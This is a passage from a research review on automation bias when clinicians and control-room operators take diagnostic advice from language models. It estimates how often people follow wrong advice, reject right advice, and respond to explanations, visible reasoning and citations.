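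Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven change in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but a rational operator could show the same pattern. In the top row of the Bayesian table, disagreement lowers the probability of the operator's hypothesis from 80% to 18%. If there is only one other explanation, the operator should switch to it and be 82% sure. Confidence in the chosen diagnosis would then rise from 80% to 97% after agreement but only to 82% after disagreement. The study also scored no option as correct, so it can't distinguish false reassurance from justified reassurance.

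Evidence from professionals mostly concerns AI systems that give a number or a classification. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts' final answers were closer to the AI's when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Some of this closeness may not reflect the AI's influence, since an expert who ignored the AI and repeated the mistake would also end up close to its estimate. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall but weakened this effect, so a short time window doesn't necessarily make false confirmation worse.

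Rosbach and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. A safeguard triggered by disagreement between operator and assistant would therefore have missed most of the errors.

Professionals often don't change their minds even when an AI correctly disagrees with them. *Reply to*, a response to critics of a study of physicians using diagnostic AI, reports 359 cases in which the AI was right and the physician was wrong. With the AI's diagnosis alone, physicians still got 170 of these wrong, so they adopted the correct advice about 53% of the time.

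How much recovery an analyst can credit depends on the assistant's agreement rates and the operator's response. Suppose operators accept half of all challenges, and accepting one always corrects a wrong diagnosis or makes a right one wrong. If 20 of 100 diagnoses start out wrong, the assistant that endorses 10% of wrong hypotheses challenges 18 of them and corrects 9. It also challenges 4 of the 80 right diagnoses and makes 2 of them wrong, which leaves 13 errors. The assistant that endorses 40% of wrong hypotheses corrects 6 and also makes 2 right ones wrong, which leaves 16. That is still fewer than the 20 errors without an assistant, but it has endorsed 8 of the 16, and a crew may be slower to abandon those when new readings arrive.

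### Asking neutral questions

The obvious remedy is for operators to leave their hypothesis out of the question. They could ask "What could explain these readings?" rather than "Is the feed pump causing this?" so that the model has less to agree with. The comparisons by Everett and colleagues and by Lopez and colleagues support this indirectly. When the models were given only the case, they copied less and avoided the loss from flawed input. However, neither study had clinicians rephrase their own questions. Leaving out a hypothesis is also a disadvantage when the hypothesis is right.

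Wording a question neutrally doesn't help much if the operator reports only the readings that fit the suspected fault. The biased accounts in the simulation by Zuo and colleagues show how selective emphasis could mislead a model. A plant could reduce this risk by having its software send the assistant a standard set of readings with every question.

If the hypothesis is already in the question, stating doubt about it may help. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident. Without that sentence, the incomplete list cut the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding it eliminated this drop and preserved the benefit of a good list, but GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous next steps. A fixated operator is also unlikely to express doubt, so the software would probably have to add the sentence.

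Zuo and colleagues raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most of the models by passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, for the diagnosis. Prompts that told models to look for bias or to separate facts from opinions were much less successful. The gain from o1-mini may have come from using a stronger model as much as from separating diagnosis from conversation.

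### Recording one's own assessment first

For nuclear control rooms, *Automation Bias* recommends that operators document their own assessment before they consult the assistant, so that its answer can't anchor their judgment. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this order with an AI system that flagged findings on X-rays. Clinicians who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags immediately. The second group also agreed with the AI more overall.

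After recording a diagnosis, however, clinicians revised it for only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. Keeping the first diagnosis helps when the AI is wrong. But recording it first, which is a remedy for automation bias, could also worsen an operator's fixation on a mistaken diagnosis and may make a second opinion less likely to correct it.

The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall advantage to having either the assistant or the physician assess a case first. Physicians scored 85% when the assistant went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the assistant-first group scored 8.9 points higher. But the physicians who worked alone first also had to show the assistant their answers, so the trial can't separate the effect of recording an assessment from the effect of disclosing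 it.

Operators could record their diagnosis but leave it out of the question they ask the assistant. Lopez and colleagues similarly recommend getting a highly agreeable model's list of diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. None of these studies tested a private record combined with a neutral question. The low revision rate for the X-ray findings suggests that the hard part would be comparing the operator's diagnosis with the model's afterwards. A procedure could require the operator to name a reading or a reversible action that would distinguish between the two diagnoses, as closing the block valve did at Three Mile Island.

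## Trials in which clinicians received correct and incorrect advice

Most of the controlled evidence on how professionals respond to a language model's advice comes from medicine. Researchers can write up a patient's case, settle the right answer in advance, and compare physicians who see good advice with others who see bad advice or none. An analyst would want to know how often people follow wrong advice and how often they err when the advice is right. Most of the trials report an average score instead, but an analyst can still put rough limits on both rates.

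### Errors planted in half of the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a trial that Ihsan Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

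Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

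Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages therefore include physicians who never saw a planted error, so the effect on those who saw one was probably larger.

### From an average score to a probability

The 14-point drop does not measure how often physicians followed wrong advice. Half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice, which reduces the average effect. The score also includes partial credit, so a physician can earn points for a sensible next test after adopting a wrong diagnosis, or lose points for weak reasoning after rejecting it.

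First-choice accuracy is closer to what an analyst needs. If the physicians given planted errors matched the other group's 90.5% accuracy on their three unaltered cases, they must have got about 61.7% right on the three flawed ones to average 76.1% over all six. The probability of a wrong diagnosis, given wrong advice, would then be about 38%, or 46% using the adjusted difference. Both figures are rough. Physicians who noticed an error may have begun to distrust the good advice too, which would mean they did better on the flawed cases than this estimate implies. The flawed cases may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

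Some of the physicians who received wrong advice would have missed the diagnosis anyway, so even the 38% is not the probability that wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. No group in the trial worked without the model, so the physicians' unaided accuracy is unknown. The table gives the two reliance rates that would fit the results at different levels of unaided accuracy. It assumes that correct advice never causes a physician to give up a right answer and that wrong advice never leads a physician to the right answer.

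| Assumed accuracy without advice | Correct-advice adoption rate | Wrong-advice resistance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 75% | About 100% |
| 70% | 68% | 88% |
| 80% | 53% | 77% |
| 90% | 5% | 69% |

In the top row, physicians never abandoned a correct diagnosis, and the planted errors only deprived them of help they would otherwise have had. In the bottom row, they abandoned nearly a third of their correct diagnoses. The trial's results fit both rows equally well, so they do not give the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice.

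The 38% figure may be more useful for an event tree because it includes physicians who rejected the incorrect advice and then made an error of their own.

The reported difference between the groups also depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If physicians were still right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 61.7% of cases with incorrect advice, those using a model that was wrong 5% of the time would be right in 89.1% of cases, 1.4 points below the group with error-free advice. But physicians who see so few errors might learn to check the advice less carefully, which would lower the 61.7%.

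### Training and on-screen warnings

Bad advice still misled these physicians after 20 hours of training, and the trial can't show whether the training helped at all. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had completed the program, so there was no untrained comparison group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

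In another trial by Qazi's group, physicians in a lower-middle-income country averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, after training in AI literacy. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, take this unusually large gain as evidence that preparation determines how much people benefit. But the trial varied access to the model, not the training, so the gain could equally reflect a low starting point.

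The evidence is better for a warning shown alongside the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In this trial, everyone's advice contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

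Everyone had been trained, so the warning provided a benefit that training had not. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It probably also overstates how well the traffic light works. There is no reason to expect other language models to repeat an error that a researcher planted, but several models may share a natural error, and the light would then stay green.

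### Trials with unaltered advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known trial of this kind, found that access to GPT-4 had almost no effect on physicians' scores. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference of 2 points with a confidence interval of −4 to 8. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

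The physicians may have received worse advice than GPT-4 gave when it ran alone, because the researchers had refined the prompt for the solo runs while the physicians wrote their own. The result therefore does not establish that the physicians ignored good advice. Physicians who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points and the others none, which would fit this explanation, but the groups were too small to establish a difference. The trial did not record what physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4, so it cannot be used to count harmful reversals, meaning right answers that become wrong after advice.

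Everett and colleagues reused these vignettes and the scoring scheme with their customized GPT-4, which compared its own analysis with the physician's. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources. In the two workflows described earlier, they averaged 82% when the advice came second and 85% when it came first. The model alone averaged 87%.

The 75% comes from the answers that physicians in the advice-second group gave before they saw the advice, so each physician served as their own comparison. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After the advice, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth four points, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases), with 11 of the 12 losing a single point. Everett and colleagues take the 12 cases as a sign that advice can interfere with performance, but they do not report whether the advice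 in those cases was wrong. The 8% is therefore a rate of harm per consultation and does not measure how often physicians followed wrong advice.

The nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues comes closest to measuring both reliance rates with a language model. Its 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed up to ten difficult cases that included images and other data. Participants in the AI group first listed up to three diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their list. Their final list contained the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for participants without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

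In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants switched to GPT-5's answer in 85 of these cases, a correct-advice adoption rate of 48%, close to the 53% in the study of diagnostic AI described earlier. In both studies, much of the lost benefit came from people who kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one.

Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. A wrong-advice resistance rate should count only cases in which GPT-5 was wrong, but the 69 appear to be all the answers in the AI group that were right at first, including those with which GPT-5 agreed. (They make up 25.4% of the group's answers, which implies a total of about 270, or roughly half of the trial's 556.) The resistance rate could therefore be lower than the nearly 99% these figures suggest. If GPT-5 was wrong in ten of those 69 cases,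 the rate would be 90%.

Listing three diagnoses also protected participants, because someone who believed a wrong suggestion could add it and still keep the right diagnosis. An operator who has to close one valve can't hedge this way.

Participants in the AI group also had the right diagnosis on their first list only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for participants who worked without AI. Chance or differences between the people in each group could explain this, but participants may also have put less effort into a first answer when they knew that advice was coming. If so, recording a first assessment, one of the proposed remedies for automation bias, would be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

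Overall, the evidence now suggests that clinicians benefit from unaltered advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone, though the effects varied widely and many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias. Sánchez reaches a more negative conclusion about open-ended diagnosis. However, he counts the trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomized one, even though the trials by Everett and Bentegeac had both appeared before his final search in August 2026.

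### Errors that nobody planted

An assistant's natural mistakes are more informative than planted ones, provided analysts can tell what clinicians would have done without seeing them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to do this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the software recorded them but hid them from the doctor.

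The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't. Counting all 29 matches as automation bias would therefore greatly overestimate it. The assistant's only input was the conversation between doctor and patient, so a wrong line of questioning could easily lead both the doctor and the assistant to the same mistake.

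The hidden suggestions allow a better estimate. About 60% of doctors would have given a different diagnosis without seeing the suggestion. Showing it raised the match rate by 16.5 points, so it swayed roughly 28% of those doctors. The sample is small, though, and the adjusted difference of 17 points has a confidence interval of −2.7 to 36.8, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate. Simulator studies in other industries could use the same design with little extra effort, since it only requires recording advice that some crews don't see.

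Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis in their first three in 75% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 65% when they could not. The gain was largest, at 44 percentage points, in the hardest quarter of cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did 8 points worse with the assistant, as the event tree predicts for tasks that people already do well. The real contrast between hard and easy cases is probably smaller, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors often got wrong. A case that a few of them missed by bad luck would count as hard and seem to benefit from the assistant.

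The table compares the five trials. Their scores measure different things, so a row should not be ranked against another.

| Trial | Model | Clinicians | Main result | Harmful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi trial | GPT-4o | 44 | 84.9% with error-free advice, 73.3% with flawed advice | No unaided answers to compare |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | 74% without, 76% with | No first answers recorded |
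| Everett and colleagues | Customized GPT-4 | 70 | 75% without, 82% or 85% with | Scores fell in 12 of 146 cases, cause not reported |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97 | 37.2% without, 57.5% with | 1 of 69 answers that were right at first |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | 13 | 65% without, 75% with | Estimated from hidden suggestions |

### Comparison with discrete advice

Many older experiments tested AI systems that give a category or a number. The best known is described in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for describing findings and deciding what to do next. They believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

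| Experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group read only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly. That figure rests on 60 readings, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports only five readers in this group. It also doesn't measure how often they resisted wrong advice, because nobody read these mammograms without a suggestion. With correct suggestions, the same group was right 82.3% of the time. If they would have been equally accurate on their own, the wrong suggestions made them misread 45% of the mammograms they would otherwise have read correctly. Their unaided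 accuracy was probably lower, since the correct suggestions would have helped them, and the true share would then be smaller.

Pathologists appeared far more resistant. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful reversals in the tumor-cell task described earlier. The 28 experts did the task first alone and later with an AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 were harmful reversals after a wrong AI estimate, which gives the paper's automation bias rate of about 7%.

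That 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate at which experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice must be higher. It would be 20% if there were 190 cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI wrong, and 50% if there were 76. The 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' 45.5%, which is a share of only the cases with wrong advice.

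Some of the 38 reversals from right to wrong may not be due to the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well say 23% two weeks later without any advice, and the study did not include a second unaided reading to measure how often this happens. Only 29 reversals were from wrong to right, so the advice did slightly more harm than good at the 25% threshold. Yet the advice brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The effect of the advice therefore depends on whether a small change in the estimate alters a decision.

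Harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 cases both with and without a ten-second countdown. The errors in those reversals averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. For HRA, this suggests that a short time window may worsen the consequences of bad advice without making people accept it more often, though 19 reversals in each condition are too few to be sure.

Discrete systems also provide evidence on omission errors. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. An assistant that leaves the right diagnosis off its list could plausibly have a similar effect, but none of the language-model trials above reports results for omissions separately.

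These trials do not show whether free text misleads clinicians more or less than a label does. Physicians in the Qazi trial were right in an estimated 62% of cases with wrong advice, compared with 20% to 46% for the radiologists. But the radiologists had to pick one of several neighboring categories, they saw a suggestion every time, and ten correct suggestions in a row had given them reason to trust the suggestions that followed. The physicians could ignore the model, and half of its advice was wrong. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A fair test would give similar clinicians the same wrong diagnosis for the same patients, as a bare label for some and as a reasoned paragraph for others.

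AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a University of Michigan study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. This supports Bye's view that existing failure modes can cover such errors, since the weakness seems to lie in how people take advice generally, but it doesn't give an analyst a probability to use.

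### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors made up 30% of the suggestions in the main mammography test and 50% of the recommendations in both Qazi trials with altered advice. Few hospitals would keep using an assistant that was wrong so often. Participants who notice several errors in an hour may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so these experiments could underestimate how often people follow wrong advice. The experiments could also overestimate it, because participants know their mistakes will not harm patients.

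Vignettes add to the uncertainty because the writer has already selected the relevant facts, and a physician who is unsure can't return to the bedside or order another test. Operators in a control room can usually check an instrument, which should help them catch wrong advice if they have time. But in a real event, the facts arrive gradually and may be wrong.

The models are also out of date. Most of these trials used advice from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Wrong advice is therefore less frequent, but users won't necessarily catch a larger share of it. A better model tends to fail on harder cases, where the user is also more likely to be wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues found this overlap even with GPT-4o. Four in ten doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its advice. Planting an error in an ordinary case removes most of this overlap, so trials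 that do this may overestimate how often users catch the errors that a good assistant still makes.

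## Experiments on explanations, visible reasoning and citations

An assistant usually gives reasons for its recommendation, and it may also add citations or visible reasoning, which is step-by-step text presented as the model's path to its answer. Operators could use any of these to catch wrong advice, but a convincing argument could also persuade them to accept it. In the event tree, these additions help if operators follow wrong advice less often without rejecting much more of the right advice. Some experiments found this effect and others did not.

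### False trust with and without an explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 people judge a model's answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation in favor of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

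The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favor | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
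| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but in their results false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Full reasoning was an improvement, because it led people to accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. Explanations arguing only for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points. With about 100 such judgments per group, chance could easily produce that increase or the 7.3-point drop seen with two-sided explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) adds a little support for two-sided explanations. It describes a study in which ten clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis.

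False trust also depends on how often the assistant is wrong, so an analyst can't apply these percentages to a plant. If 5% of the answers had been wrong instead of half, false trust with full reasoning would have been under 4%, even with no change in the rates at which people accepted right answers and wrong answers. An analyst building an event tree needs those two acceptance rates.

### Explanations in place of the source

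A larger experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found a much clearer harm. In it, 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had retrieved from it, or an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

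Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81% to 86%, but the explanation group accepted 86.5% of all answers, compared with 71.5% for the article group and 64.7% for the passage group. The two error rates in the table follow from these acceptance rates and each group's accuracy.

| Available support | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
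| Full article | About 26% | About 9% | 46 seconds |
| Retrieved passages | About 19% | About 16% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | About 60% | About 2% | 25 seconds |

The explanation group could not open the article, so the experiment compares an explanation with the source article rather than with an answer alone. The 60% is close to the 58% that Palod and colleagues found for one-sided explanations, and their participants accepted nearly as many wrong answers without any explanation. Explanations may therefore do harm mainly because people read them instead of the source. Irons and colleagues interpret the result similarly, citing earlier research in which automation that gathers information usually helps people, while automation that recommends a decision makes them worse at detecting its errors.

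The instructions may also have strengthened the effect by describing the explanation as the work of "a different AI" that would check the answer. An operator who asks an assistant to justify its own recommendation has less reason to treat the reply as a second opinion.

### Finding a flaw in visible reasoning

Visible reasoning gives the reader something to check, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between whether a model's reasoning text is correct and whether its answer is correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning, or finding none, may therefore be a weak guide to whether the answer is right.

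Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people find flaws in a model's reasoning. They showed 800 crowdworkers one reasoning chain each, in which a model judged whether the behavior in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. The participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the chains with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with a planted fabrication, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged an error in 15.5% of the chains that had none.

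People who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as those who had read a sound chain of reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. An operator on shift usually gets no such prompt, so could well miss more errors. In the earlier pump example, good reasons for the other three steps would not reveal the missing check of the suction valve.

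*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a far more encouraging result with 50 participants. They checked GPT-5's solutions to short arithmetic, logic and factual problems, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, these figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, even though this was the most popular format. Operators' preferences are therefore not reliable evidence that a display helps them catch errors.

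The sample was small, but the two studies are easy to reconcile. Lim and colleagues planted only miscalculations and false premises, which a reader can find by checking each line. They did not test missing steps. Their participants also worked on problems that have definite answers, whereas people can disagree about a moral judgment.

### Confident wording and displays of uncertainty

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Park and colleagues came close with an experiment that varied the tone of the model's reasoning, using words such as "might" and "definitely". People flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged reasoning chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone barely changed how much they agreed with the model or trusted it.

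Those percentages appear to include the chains without errors, because they average 46%, while people flagged about 58% of the flawed chains. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also led people to miss some real errors.

Showing a model's uncertainty as a number or color doesn't reliably help people judge its answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the model's uncertainty about individual words made people agree with the model more. Showing its uncertainty about each reasoning step led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

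Villavicencio and colleagues used uncertainty scores from the model itself and kept them realistic, including the overconfidence in wrong answers. A better score might be more effective, as the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues may have been.

### Radiologists with visible reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that visible reasoning helps professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One kind of output was a plain answer that named a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another was a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, and the third described the reasoning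 steps towards one diagnosis.

| Output | Model's accuracy | Gain over no assistance | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Visible reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain with visible reasoning was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points.

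Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' better ability to assess the model's output. With visible reasoning, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much less often than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the plain answer, so there is no sign that the reasoning exposed additional errors. They followed right diagnoses more often than with the plain answer.

The reasoning version was also correct in one more of the 20 cases than the plain answer. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time and wrong ones at least 25% of the time, so they were right in at most about 75% of the cases the model got wrong. The extra correct case could therefore account for roughly 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference between these two groups.

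Spitzer and colleagues also compared only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists were right in 94% of these with visible reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the plain answer, and reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers object that this comparison removes the cases where the assistance made the most difference, and report that radiologists still did better with reasoning in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But the high scores suggest that the model was right in most of the remaining cases, so these cases provide little evidence about how radiologists handle wrong advice.

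The first item on the ranked list was wrong in seven cases. In three of them the right diagnosis was lower on the list, yet most radiologists still gave the first item. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. That would not explain why they also passed over right answers on the list. Some radiologists might have made the same mistakes unaided, and the list was wrong in more cases than the other versions. The gap of more than 30 points is still a good reason to test ranked lists before giving them to operators.

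### Citations that appear to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied CORA, a dermatology assistant that retrieves sources and cites them. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer. Before making a final choice, they rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

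When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted CORA's answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did.

This is an association, not a randomized effect. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. Difficult questions may also make physicians unsure and produce plausible citations. The 34.8% estimate has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

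Physicians had good reason to consider whether citations seemed to support CORA. In disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where a citation seemed to support its answer and 50 of the 75 where none did. If physicians had always switched to CORA's answer when a citation seemed to support it, they would have been right in 84% of those 144 cases, but they were right in 70%. They also switched too rarely when no citation seemed supportive, since CORA's answers were still right twice as often as their own.

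The published counts and percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the error rate for each branch of an event tree.

| CORA's answer | Apparent citation support | Decisions | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 46 | 38 (83%) |
| Wrong | No | 46 | 23 (50%) |
| Right | Yes | 522 | 32 (6%) |
| Right | No | 122 | 35 (29%) |

The rates for wrong answers include physicians who were already wrong before they saw CORA's answer. Working alone, physicians were wrong on 48% of the decisions CORA got wrong and 27% of those it got right. CORA's natural errors were therefore concentrated on questions that people also found hard, as in the Spanish trial with hidden suggestions.

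Other studies are more favorable to citations. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people in that experiment were better at judging answers when they checked the sources, but still relied on some wrong answers. The same paper cites research in which people often did not open the links. Checking sources matters because the audit *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations from models with web search distorted their sources.

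In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation opened a small window showing the analysis steps behind a claim about data, so readers could compare the claim directly with the result. Readers judged correct claims to be more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than when claims appeared without an explanation. CORA also displayed its passages on screen and highlighted the relevant sentences, but a passage about the right disease or drug may not show which treatment is correct.

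### Why the results differ

Expertise explains only part of the disagreement. When the reasoning was visible, the radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses and the high school graduates accepted 54% of wrong answers. But the specialists in the dermatology study abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In the false-trust experiment, participants who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 64% with full reasoning. For those who said they couldn't solve the problem, full reasoning raised accuracy from 47% to 59%. These subgroups were small, but the results suggest that reasoning may help people who can't solve a problem themselves and distract those who already know the answer.

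Whether people could check the advice explains more of the results. People did well when the evidence was in front of them and bore directly on the claim, as with the retrieved passages and the short arithmetic steps. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people reviewed recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Six noticed that a recommendation broke a requirement in their instructions, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted a source they had to click a button to see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

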